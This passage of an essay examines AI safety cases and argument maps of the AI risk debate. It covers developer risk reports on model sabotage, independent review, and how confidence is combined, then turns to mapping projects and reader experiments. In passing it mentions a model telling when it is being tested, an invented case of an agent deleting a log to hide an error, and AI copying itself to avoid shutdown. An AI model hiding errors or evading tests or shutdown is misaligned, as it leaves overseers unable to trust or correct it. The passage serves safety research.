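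Another blank box concerns whether small errors in the debate could change its outcome. The blanks are useful because they show which claims lack evidence and what depends on them. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The institute based the alignment section of its research agenda on the sketch.

### What developers and standards bodies ask for

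Companies now produce arguments of this kind for real models. Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models would sabotage work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It called the document a "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have met a predetermined level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out the sabotage argument as numbered claims. The first is about what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and the second is about the results of alignment tests.

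Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was last updated in April. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, the framework requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly.

Feakins and colleagues criticise most AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests are only one part of the case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, partly meets this criticism. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which rewards shape the model's behaviour. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of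 capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power don't have.

Standards bodies have contributed much less. The GSN standard covers how to present an argument, not how safe an AI system has to be. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) turned the notation into a machine-readable vocabulary, which should make it easier for software to search and check a safety case. Carmakers have an international standard, ISO 26262, for deciding how much assurance a given risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

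### One author and one conclusion

A public debate map can contain both the claim that a model is safe to release and the claim that it isn't, with arguments for each, without settling the question. In a safety case, the developer chooses the conclusion and how to break it down, and critics can only challenge what is there. Ideally, a safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an unresolved doubt should delay the release. But a doubt can't delay the release if nobody records it, and the people best placed to record it work for the company that wants to release the model.

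Critics therefore worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that you are right. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case gathers evidence from the start of development. This makes it harder to invent a justification at the end, but the safety case's author still chooses which evidence to gather.

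Assurance 2.0 tries to solve the problem by requiring a search for defeaters and having people build counter-cases. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist for this, which includes the question "Have you sought out relevant evidence against the safety claim?" In their example, a developer notices that the test it chose is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one, since a model's failure on a very hard test is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

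According to the journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague of the people who wrote a safety case to write a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to respond, and each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the training run. This ensures that someone makes the opposing argument, but that person works for the same company.

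Others have proposed reading the safety case alongside a full "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

Independent review is the most convincing reply, and there is some evidence that it finds problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR (2026) then reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely, which METR thought Anthropic's argument had missed.

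An omission like that is hard to record on a map because no existing claim is about the missing possibility. The objection fits most naturally against a side-claim that the argument covers every case, so such side-claims are worth drawing even when they have no supporting evidence, as in the cyber template.

Review also depends on access and on someone requesting it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that a trust with the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that people outside a company can't confirm that the system in a published safety case is the one they are using.

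### Why multiplying confidence can mislead

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, though they expect developers to be more confident in some than in others. Barrett and colleagues tried attaching probabilities to a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days.

That part has seven components. For illustration, they assigned probabilities of 0.6 to detecting attacks in time, 0.9 to revising the safety case in time and 0.8 to taking the system offline in time, given the evidence for each. Four side-claims, about matters such as whether the evidence is trustworthy, received 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. There are two simple ways to combine the figures:

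- **Multiply the probabilities:** 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17
- **Add up the doubts, as in the rule for joint premises:** 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the guaranteed confidence is 0

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the components are independent. Here they probably aren't, because the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may all depend on the same team and budget. Without independence, the seven probabilities are compatible with any overall confidence from 0 to 0.6, the lowest of the seven.

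Multiplying also penalises detailed arguments. If an author splits a claim held with 90% confidence into three steps and is 95% sure of each, the product is about 86%, even though reviewers can now check the reasoning more easily. The penalty grows with the number of components. To be 95% confident in the seven-component claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, and a complete safety case has far more than seven. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, but two assessors may make different corrections.

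The more dangerous mistake is to treat arguments as independent when they rest on the same assumption. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Suppose a developer has two arguments that a model is safe and is 90% confident in each. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if all the doubt about both comes from one shared assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested, they fail together and the chance is 10%, ten times higher than multiplying would suggest.

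Even a correct figure is easy to misread. If we are 95% confident that a system poses no unacceptable risk, the remaining 5% is the chance that the risk is above the acceptable level, whether slightly or far above it, and not the chance of disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. The 95% measures how often the forecasts are right, not how hard it will rain when they are wrong.

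Another approach is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 6 out of 8. This avoids invented probabilities, but an author can improve the score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them. The two unresolved defeaters might also matter more than the other six together.

The probabilities are more useful for deciding what to investigate first. In Barrett and colleagues' example, settling the doubt about monitoring would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while settling the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. If the two take equal effort, the developer should start with monitoring.

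Before multiplying anything, the developer should use "relies on" links to look for assumptions that several arguments share.

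## Building and maintaining a shared map

People have built maps of the whole AI risk debate with grants, volunteers and spare time, and several maps stopped growing when one of these ran out. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to pay for a safety case, but no organisation has the same reason to pay for a map of the whole debate.

### Horn's wall charts

One of the largest early argument maps covers a neighbouring debate, over whether machines can think. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Robert Horn, a visiting scholar at Stanford, mapped the dispute that followed. *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate* (Horn, Yoshimi and Deering, 1997) reports that his team of four had collected almost 600 claims and rebuttals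 from about 300 sources. A year later the total was more than 800, from almost 400 scholars. By then Horn had worked on the project for four and a half years, and the debate had turned out to be much bigger than he expected. The team published the work in 1999 as seven paper maps, each three feet by four.

Horn's *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998), a longer account with almost the same title, gives eleven rules for what to include. The team only used arguments from established publications, which ruled out newsgroups and email. If several people had made the same argument, the team normally used the earliest or best-known version. It left out asides that nobody had followed up, and arguments so tentative that readers couldn't tell what the author was claiming. Horn compares the tentative arguments to a lake that "may exist", which map-makers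 rarely draw. The team also included a few outrageous arguments for fun.

Some of these rules would cause problems in a map of AI risk. Much of that debate takes place on forums. Manheim's six arguments about brains and compute, for example, come from a forum comment. Many of the debate's claims are also tentative because they are forecasts. "AI might automate AI research by 2030" belongs on the map, as long as the map-maker keeps the "might".

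*Can computers think?*, from the online mapping tool DebateGraph, notes that the paper maps took a small team many years to make, that the debate continued after they were printed, and that the sheets had limited space. In 2007 DebateGraph copied the maps to the web and let anyone interested edit them.

### Durland's two graphs

Durland drew his map of the research on poverty and terrorism in an old free version of Semantica Pro. He called the map a toy model. His *Epistemic maps for AI debates or for other issues* (2021) shows it in screenshots, so readers could look at it but not add to it.

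His AI policy graph was more ambitious and was meant to help people decide whether to support proposals such as restricting AI collaboration between the US and China. He spent one to two months building it in ORA-Lite, a free network program from Carnegie Mellon University that didn't seem to let several people work at once. The graph had separate shapes for claims, policy proposals, research questions and variables, but many of its links were still placeholders with no stated relation.

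Then the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, rejected Durland's grant application. He writes in *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* that he would normally have carried on. But he had spent dozens of hours, perhaps a few hundred, on projects that nobody ended up caring about, and he no longer trusted himself to judge which were valuable. He put a copy of the graph on Kumu, a website for viewing network diagrams, and froze the project.

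### The Society Library's graphs

The Society Library works on a much larger scale. Its map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 references. Its founder, Jamie Joyce, gives these figures in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a reply to a critic of argument maps. The map took roughly 8,000 hours, which works out to about 80 minutes per item. Work stopped when the grant ran out, and the map is still unfinished.

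In 2023 the library started work on AI safety. *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI* asked experts to suggest papers, articles, positions and group chats. The library also held working sessions at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, including one on "AI Will Save the World", an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Dawson took part and describes the session in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*. The organisers handed out a spreadsheet with all 320 sentences of the essay and a list of 128 summarised claims. Participants added arguments that supported, refuted or refined them.

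A spreadsheet with one row per sentence has no good place for some of the best objections. Andreessen argues that AI won't decide to kill people because it isn't alive and never will be. Dawson replies that AI might come alive, and that being alive has no direct bearing on whether AI could kill us all. The second point is an undercut, because it would still apply if Andreessen were right that AI will never be alive. A participant has to attach it to one sentence, where it looks like a denial of that sentence.

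The library now uses language models and search agents to build its graphs. JamieTheJoyce's Hacker News post *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs* links to a page on AI alignment as an example of progress. Joyce says the newer maps are ten times the size of the nuclear one.

### Smaller projects and those active in 2026

*A mapping of claims about AI risk*, a spreadsheet by the research group AI Impacts, matches claims across 14 sources from 2008 to 2023. AI Impacts says the matches are closely related concepts rather than identical ones, and that a claim may be a step in an argument in one source and an item in a list of safety problems in another.

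*A new process for mapping discussions* (Young, 2024) introduced FindingConsensus.AI, a map of people's opinions. It shows where public figures probably stand on particular questions about AI, based on what they have said.

Kialo is a public debating website where users add short pro and con claims under a thesis, then under each other's claims, and vote on how much each claim matters. Durland is a fan of Kialo, but in *Epistemic maps for AI debates or for other issues* he calls it much narrower than what he wanted, because it only allows arguments for and against.

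Two of the projects were active in 2026. *Arguments Map* is meant to cover the arguments about AI safety, along with their assumptions and sources, so that people can identify their own position and see what it implies. Its builder keeps it in the note-taking program Obsidian and plans to turn it into a public site.

The Longterm Wiki is already public and had 641 pages around February 2026. The Foresight Institute's page on Ozzie Gooen, who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, describes it as his main current project. An earlier version of its debate section, EA Crux Project's *Key Debates in AI Safety*, lists seven disputes, including whether to pause AI development. The page for each dispute has arguments for and against, ratings of their strength, and a tentative verdict. Four other pages present formal arguments, with evidence and objections for each step.

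Most of these projects label their links in some way:

| Map | Links | Who adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Horn's paper maps | supported by, disputed by, interpreted as | Horn's team |
| Durland's AI policy graph | some relations, many placeholders | Durland |
| Society Library's graphs | more than 20, including "presupposes" and "is a counterexample to" | researchers, now with AI |
| Andreessen spreadsheet | supports, refutes, refines | anyone with the spreadsheet |
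| AI Impacts' spreadsheet | closely related | AI Impacts |
| FindingConsensus.AI | a person's estimated view on a question | Young |
| Kialo | pro, con | any user |
| Longterm Wiki's debate pages | for, against, objection to a step | the wiki's editors, who invite contributions |
| *Arguments Map* | not yet public | its builder |

A link's label isn't always precise enough for a program to use. Horn counts extensions and qualifications as support, and complaints about an argument's emphasis as disputes. His arrows show the reading order of the boxes, not a logical relation. If a program applied Dung's rules to the maps, a complaint about emphasis could defeat the claim it was aimed at. This didn't matter to Horn, who made the maps for people to read, but it means nobody can simply add the calculations later.

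### Who edits the map

A paid team can apply the same rules throughout, but its work stops when the funding runs out. Durland suggested a cheap version, a "librarian corps" of about 20 interns and junior researchers with flexible hours, supervised by at most one full-time senior person. The corps would maintain the graph and answer requests for research. Durland recognised that the plan assumes junior researchers can do most of the work and don't have more valuable work to do.

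Open editing removes the need for paid editors, but only if volunteers join and keep contributing. Arbital and PriorityWiki, two earlier reference projects with much the same audience, never became the lasting resources their founders wanted, although the newer LessWrong wiki did find regular users.

Editors have to keep the map current. A Longterm Wiki page from early 2026 values Anthropic at $380 billion, a figure someone must update whenever the company raises money. Claims about what AI can't do go out of date just as quickly and are harder to notice, because an objection based on an old AI model still sounds plausible. A map of this debate should therefore give such claims a review date. Each Society Library node has an edit history, which helps readers tell old claims from recently checked ones.

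A middle option is to let anyone suggest a claim or link and have a small team decide what goes in. A commenter on Young's announcement proposed something similar for FindingConsensus.AI. A language model would sort public figures' statements by issue and judge where each person stood, and Young or a colleague would approve the results before they appeared on the site. This approach reduces the team's typing more than the number of judgements it has to make, and the team still needs funding.

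### Identifiers, layers and lists

The shared identifiers that Durland wanted for merging maps are feasible for sources, since a paper or dataset is the same whoever cites it. Claims are much harder to match. AI Impacts compared only 14 sources and still couldn't treat its matches as exact, so software that merged claims automatically would attach objections to claims that their authors had never made. It would be safer to merge the sources and mark similar claims as possible matches until a person has compared their wording.

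Durland also proposed combining maps by letting people publish their contributions in "layers". Readers would download the layers they wanted, and organisations could recommend sets of them. Layers suit disputes about interpretation. For instance, one layer could treat Bostrom's argument for extinction risk and Müller and Cannon's reconstruction as the same argument, and another could keep them apart. But if every group chooses its own layers, the groups lose the common reference that a shared map is supposed to provide. Someone therefore still has to choose a default layer.

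Many readers won't want a graph. Durland expected policymakers to prefer a list that starts from one question, such as whether to support rules on AI interpretability, and opens further points when they click. The Society Library offers its nuclear map both as a graph and as an interactive document, and AI Impacts provides a short table alongside its spreadsheet. In a list, a claim that bears on two questions must either appear twice or have a cross-reference, but this matters little to someone with one question.

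### Who decides a disputed link

Horn's team stuck closely to the authors' words and left readers to weigh the arguments. Many students found this frustrating, and scholars who saw the maps asked, "So, what's the answer?" But the team still had to interpret what it read when condensing difficult papers into a few lines and deciding where each claim belonged and which other claims it answered.

Letting anyone edit doesn't necessarily settle such questions, because people who reject the question a map is built around can't fix it by editing individual links. The first comment on DebateGraph's announcement came from a self-described hardline follower of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought virtually every box on the maps was confused. DebateGraph replied that the confusion could lie in the debate or in the map, and that open editing lets people correct either. It conceded that this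 reader might want to delete some of the maps.

The problem is more personal when a map attributes views to living people. Another commenter told Young that public figures should be able to opt out of FindingConsensus.AI, and Young asked whether they should also be able to opt out of newspaper articles. The comparison is fair, but a journalist can quote a hedged statement in full, while anyone sorting people by position has to decide which side the statement falls on. A reasonable rule is that authors can correct a map's account of their claims but can't veto objections to those claims.

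*Arguments Map* is meant to be as unbiased as possible, but its builder also calls it "utterly ridiculous" not to consider AI a threat. Disclosing this view is better than hiding it, but the view gives sceptics a good reason to want someone else to check the links that count against their position.

For each disputed link, the map should record who drew it, their reason, and the rival version. Software can then calculate the result with each version. Some disputed links change the result, as happened in the map of Chalmers's argument. An editor should spend time on those and leave the others marked as disputed.

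### Why few people use argument maps

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he always turns down grant applications for argument-mapping projects, having seen a dozen fail. He thinks real debates almost never correspond to arguments that anyone could map. His examples include the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy, which immediately raises the questions of how much, compared with what, and how to weigh the economy against lives and civil rights.

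Joyce, who had Claude rewrite her reply in Alexander's style, answers that each of these questions becomes a node with its own evidence and objections. The nuclear map shows that a team can record a debate in this much detail, but the graph is too big to display all at once.

Alexander also doubts that people who argue online want a more rigorous way to do it. Joyce agrees and says maps are for people who have to understand an argument they aren't part of, such as a councillor who has to vote the next day. She reports that a mediator brought the library in to help cities with ballot decisions, that OpenAI's policy team asked it for maps, and that xAI asked it to present its methods. This is evidence that institutions are interested, but not that a map led any of them to a better decision.

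Contributors have little to gain personally. A writer can attract attention by restating a known point well or by presenting the evidence in a favourable order, but a map merges restatements of the same claim and removes the order. Academics also need citations, and they are unlikely to get them for adding a node to somebody else's graph.

Wikipedia is the usual counterexample to the claim that contributors need credit. Copyright Evidence, a catalogue of studies, summarises one that used interviews and historical records to compare Wikipedia with similar projects that failed. The study concluded that giving contributors little credit or ownership helped to attract them. But it also attributed Wikipedia's success to low barriers to contributing and to people already knowing what an encyclopedia was. Few people know what a typed argument map is, and they have to learn its labels before they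 can add anything. Software could lower that barrier by letting people write ordinary prose, then suggesting claims and links for them to approve.

Critics of Kialo also find it less pleasant to read than an essay. They say some claims have an overwhelming number of objections while others lack obvious ones. Advocates offer lists and documents, and say that any map saves time compared with reading the literature. One graduate student, going from memory, told Horn that his maps would have saved 500 hours in the first year of a philosophy degree. Durland guessed that a graph might halve the time a researcher spends on a literature review.

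Kialo's votes also do little to show which arguments matter. The Longterm Wiki instead rates each argument, and the earlier version of its pages defines a "strong" argument as "widely accepted, hard to refute". An argument can have one of these qualities without the other, and a reader then can't tell which one the rating reflects. A newcomer would especially want to find unpopular arguments that nobody has answered. Durland replied that trusted organisations could pick out the most useful layers, but someone would then have to choose the organisations. Neither approach comes with evidence that its rankings pick out the best arguments.

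A more fundamental objection is that progress in disputes about AI safety is limited by what people can put into words. An engineer who has trained many models may strongly suspect that a safety method will fail on larger ones but be unable to state the premises behind that suspicion. Some AI safety researchers doubt that a map would add much to double crux, a conversational method they already use, in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds.

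Durland's best reply is that much of what researchers know goes unpublished for more mundane reasons, such as a word limit or a project too small for a paper. A map could include this knowledge. Koçak and colleagues' language models supplied many implicit premises, which is partial evidence that a map can also include unstated reasons. But a plausible premise supplied by a model isn't necessarily the engineer's actual reason. Joyce concedes a related point to Alexander, that people often disagree about how to frame a question, and that a map doesn't fix this.

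Finally, similar projects have a poor record. One commenter told Durland that brilliant people had spent many years of their lives on tools for knowledge representation, which store what people know in a form that computers can process, "usually with marginal results". Joyce says she has made or looked at about 168 projects that try to structure debate, and she agrees with Alexander about most of them.

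Advocates expect better mainly because language models have greatly reduced the work of extraction, and this is the reply with the most evidence behind it. The Society Library's larger maps and Koçak and colleagues' podcast study would have taken a very long time to produce by hand. However, models still make many mistakes about links, and Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the gap to the security field*, a summary of a talk by Joyce on AI safety, lists linking premises by their meaning as an unsolved difficulty. Checking also takes time. A map ten times the size of the nuclear one would have about 58,600 items, and one person spending two minutes on each would need around 1,950 hours, roughly a working year, to check them all once.

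Instead of consulting the map, anyone can now ask a chatbot for the best objections to a claim and get an answer suited to what they already know. A shared map has to offer something the chatbot doesn't, such as claims that other people have checked and a record of who changed what. Joyce expects that language models may eventually be able to provide this reliably by themselves, and she would then consider the library's mission accomplished.

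## Testing whether a map helps its readers

Only an experiment can show whether a typed argument map gives people something that an essay or a chatbot doesn't. The interviews about GroundWork didn't compare it with another program, and the forecasting tests of argument graphs mostly measured language models. Related tools have had better trials, but these usually compare a map with prose or with no aid. Even the closest trials don't compare the same map with and without labels on its links.

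Most of these trials report an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group.

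### Courses in argument mapping

The largest claimed benefits of argument mapping come from teaching. In the late 1990s the University of Melbourne began developing a course in which students spent a semester practising with mapping software. They took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test before and after, and their scores rose by about 20%, an effect size of 0.87. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses. The average effect size was about 0.7 overall and 0.85 in the 15 courses where mapping was the main activity.

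Van Gelder estimates that students improve by about 0.11 during a semester at university whatever they study, which leaves a gain of roughly 0.6 from the courses. Critical-thinking teaching of all kinds averaged 0.34 in a meta-analysis that van Gelder cites, and 0.30 in a later one summarised by TUM Clearinghouse (2023), a German service that reviews education research. Mapping therefore looks about twice as effective. But the courses with the most mapping also had plenty of homework and instructors who were very good at mapping, and before-and-after studies can't separate their effects from that of mapping. Van Gelder wrote that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial.

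The choice of test may also make the courses look more effective than they are. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which students took both the California test and the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The effects were three times smaller on the LSAT.

Cullen and colleagues therefore used the LSAT to evaluate their own 12-week seminar at Princeton. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students mapped excerpts from philosophy papers in class, then spent about five and a half hours a week on further mapping exercises. Instructors commented on their maps every week. The researchers recruited 56 other students for comparison, looking mainly for people who had wanted a place in the seminar but hadn't got one.

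By the end, the seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly than at the start, and the others answered 0.5 more. The effect size was 0.71. Part of the gap may reflect the seminar students' lower starting scores (15.9 against 17.4), which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues lowered their estimate of the benefit from 2.1 questions to 1.5. A grader who didn't know which students had written which essays also gave the seminar students higher marks (effect size 0.87), though only 15 of the 59 essays came from the seminar.

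The maps in this seminar had typed links labelled "because" and "however", a bracket grouping joint premises, and dashed borders around implicit premises. The comparison students had no training in analysing arguments, and Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of an intensive course with constant feedback. Visitors to a public map of AI risk would have neither the course nor the feedback, and most would read maps drawn by other people.

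### The same argument as text and as a map

Experiments that show people a finished map are closer to that situation. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, describe an unpublished pilot in which people recruited online read an argument for a wall on the US border with Mexico, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Among prose readers, opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did, but this bias disappeared among map readers. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument 0.63 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose.

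A diagram might simply look clever, so Cullen and Sharma also tested a jumbled map that looked similar but had its claims in the wrong places. Its readers were about as biased as those who read the prose, which suggests that the logical structure made the difference, not the boxes and colours. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the jumbling destroyed the whole argument. An argument can also seem intelligent without being right, and the pilot was small, with fewer than 300 participants across the three versions.

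*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map helps people reach correct answers. A language model explained its answers to puzzles, and 204 people saw the explanations either as an argument map with support and objection links or as text with headings and bullet points. Both versions had the same content. Participants answered each of 15 questions themselves, saw the explanation, and could then change their answer. For five of the questions, the explanation argued for a wrong answer.

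On verbal logic puzzles, people with the map followed the wrong explanations 14 percentage points less often and replaced them with the correct answer 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles. On visual puzzles, which involve completing a pattern of shapes, the map made people 23 points worse at correcting the model's errors.

The AI risk debate is verbal and hard, so the first result is more relevant to it. But some of the gain may come from a general suspicion of explanations. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the map gave the most protection against wrong explanations, but it also made them more likely to reject right ones. When Wang and colleagues counted right and wrong explanations together, they found no clear improvement in people's decisions across the verbal puzzles. People also found the verbal maps more demanding and less satisfying than the text,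 so the designer of a public map shouldn't judge it by how much visitors enjoy it.

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 18 student volunteers a task similar to looking for a crux. The students had to identify the main point behind a majority answer and the step where the reasoning for a rival answer diverged from it. They worked from a graph of the reasoning for each answer, 12 separate explanations with a tally of votes, or a transcript of a debate between language models. Accuracy was about the same (82%, 82% and 79%), but the median time was 3.4 minutes with the graph, 5.1 with the tally and 4.4 with the transcript. The graph showed only the best-supported reasoning for the two answers, so the students may have been faster because they had less to read.

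*Glassbox* (2026) compares four map formats, including Toulmin's roles and a Bayesian network, but has not yet tested their effect on readers. A language model sets out its reasoning in one of the formats. In the published tests, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the model's ordinary reasoning, and the largest drops were about 5 points. The researchers plan to study whether the maps help people detect planted errors.

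### Marking evidence as consistent or inconsistent

Intelligence analysts have long used something close to typed links. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method from the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer, the analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Each cell records whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with the hypothesis, and the analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. "Inconsistent" is looser here than in an argument map, because it can simply mean that the evidence would be surprising if the hypothesis were true.

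*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who had just trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then used it gave less coherent probabilities, and were marginally less accurate, than analysts from the same cohort who had done neither. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts in this experiment had reached their conclusions. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and the evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was only mixed. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reported a new experiment with 227 people and less reliable evidence, in which ACH again did not make probabilities more coherent.

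An invented example shows one reason why. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file just after making an error, either to hide the error or just to tidy up. If this timing is four times as likely when an agent is hiding something, an analyst might mark it as consistent with hiding and inconsistent with tidying, so the table favors hiding. But if only 5% of deletions are attempts to hide something, the odds of hiding are 5 × 4 to 95, a probability of about 17%. The table records neither the 5% nor the factor of four. Dhami and colleagues make the general point that ACH departs from the laws of probability when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as they did in the experiment.

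These results are a reason not to use labels alone to produce a forecast. They are weaker evidence about other uses of typed links, because the trials mainly judged people on their probabilities. The trials didn't test whether the table helped analysts work out which conclusions to revise when a source turned out to be unreliable.

### Groups that build Bayesian networks

Influence models have done better in tests of probability. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that helps groups with no experience of Bayesian networks to build them. Members draft their own versions, see each other's work and revise, a method called the Delphi process. The program then calculates the probabilities. BARD came out of a US intelligence research programme that funded four academic teams to develop better ways for groups to reason.

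The BARD team evaluated the parts separately before testing the whole system. In one experiment, people working alone with the program solved probability problems better than people who had only general training in probability, with an effect size of 0.8. In another, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues found that even minimal exchanges with others improved the networks that individuals drew, with effect sizes of 0.5 to 1.3. The final experiment randomly assigned 256 people to work either in one of 25 teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. Over three problems, the teams outperformed the people working alone by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

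The last result is very large, but the teams had several members, special training and report templates as well as a network. The first experiment is better evidence about the network because everyone in it worked alone. The problems also had correct answers that could be calculated from the information provided, which gives a program that does the calculation a large advantage. Disputes about AI risk rarely come with the figures needed for such calculations.

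### Whether finding the crux brings people together

Many people want a map of AI risk because it might show where a disagreement lies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to locate the disagreement through discussion and forecasting. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were domain experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

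They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

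The groups also looked for questions that could serve as cruxes, most of which would be answered by 2030. The best question for bringing them together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

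One reason for such a small reduction is that a question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative question for a concerned forecaster and another for a sceptic. If both questions were about the same event, the figures would be:

| | Now | If the event happens (20% likely) | If it doesn't (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
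| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Gap | 24 points | 2.8 points | 29.3 points |

The average gap afterwards would be 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points again. In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happens can't be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts. A map-maker looking for a question whose answer can be expected to narrow the gap should therefore record how likely each side thinks the event is, as well as how much it would change their minds.

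The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to severe harm from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. So much of their disagreement is about forecasts and causes, as Koçak and colleagues found in their podcast study. The groups also disagreed about what counts as a good reason, with the concerned group giving more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and the sceptics wanting to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. A typed map is good at displaying arguments with several steps, so it may do little to persuade such sceptics.

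The project had no comparison group and didn't test a map, so it can't show what a map would have added. But it is good evidence that people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. A test of a map should therefore measure whether readers can find a crux rather than whether they end up agreeing.

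### A test for a map of AI risk

A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same material in different forms. Prose, an influence model and a typed map are the obvious three, but an influence model differs from a typed map in more than its labels. The test therefore needs a fourth version:

| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Prose | An essay with headings that states every relation in words |
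| Influence model | Variables, plain arrows and probabilities |
| Typed map | Claims and labelled links |
| Unlabelled map | The same claims and links as the typed map, but without the labels |

Every group should get the same sources, probabilities and amount of training. If a version doesn't display the sources and probabilities, its readers should get them in a separate list. A fifth group could read the prose with a chatbot's help, since many people would do this in practice.

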